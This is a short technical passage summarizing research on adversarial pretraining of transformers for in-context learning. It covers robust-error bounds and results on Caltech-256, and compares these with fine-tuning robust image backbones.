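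Kumano shows that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially pretrained on T tasks, comes within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible robust error on any task in the family, including unseen ones, where N is the number of examples. With ordinary pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in simple cases where the ordinary and robust classifiers are the same. To get equally close to the lowest possible error for each kind of prediction, the model still needs on the order of √d examples for robust prediction, where d is the input dimension, but only one for clean prediction. Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap for ordinary learning.

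This setting differs greatly from fine-tuning an image backbone. All the tasks are rotations of one another, with the same mean and covariance, while images of birds and aircraft differ by much more than a rotation. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real images and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. But each task had only two classes, and the inputs were 512 numbers summarizing each image, not its pixels. The attacker changed those numbers directly, within an ℓ2 limit, so the results aren't comparable with accuracies under an ℓ∞ attack on pixels.

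In-context learning also differs in that it doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase what the model learned in pretraining. The nearest equivalent for an image backbone is to keep the robust features fixed and train only a head on clean images. On Caltech-256, this preserved most of the robustness of Hua and colleagues' Swin.
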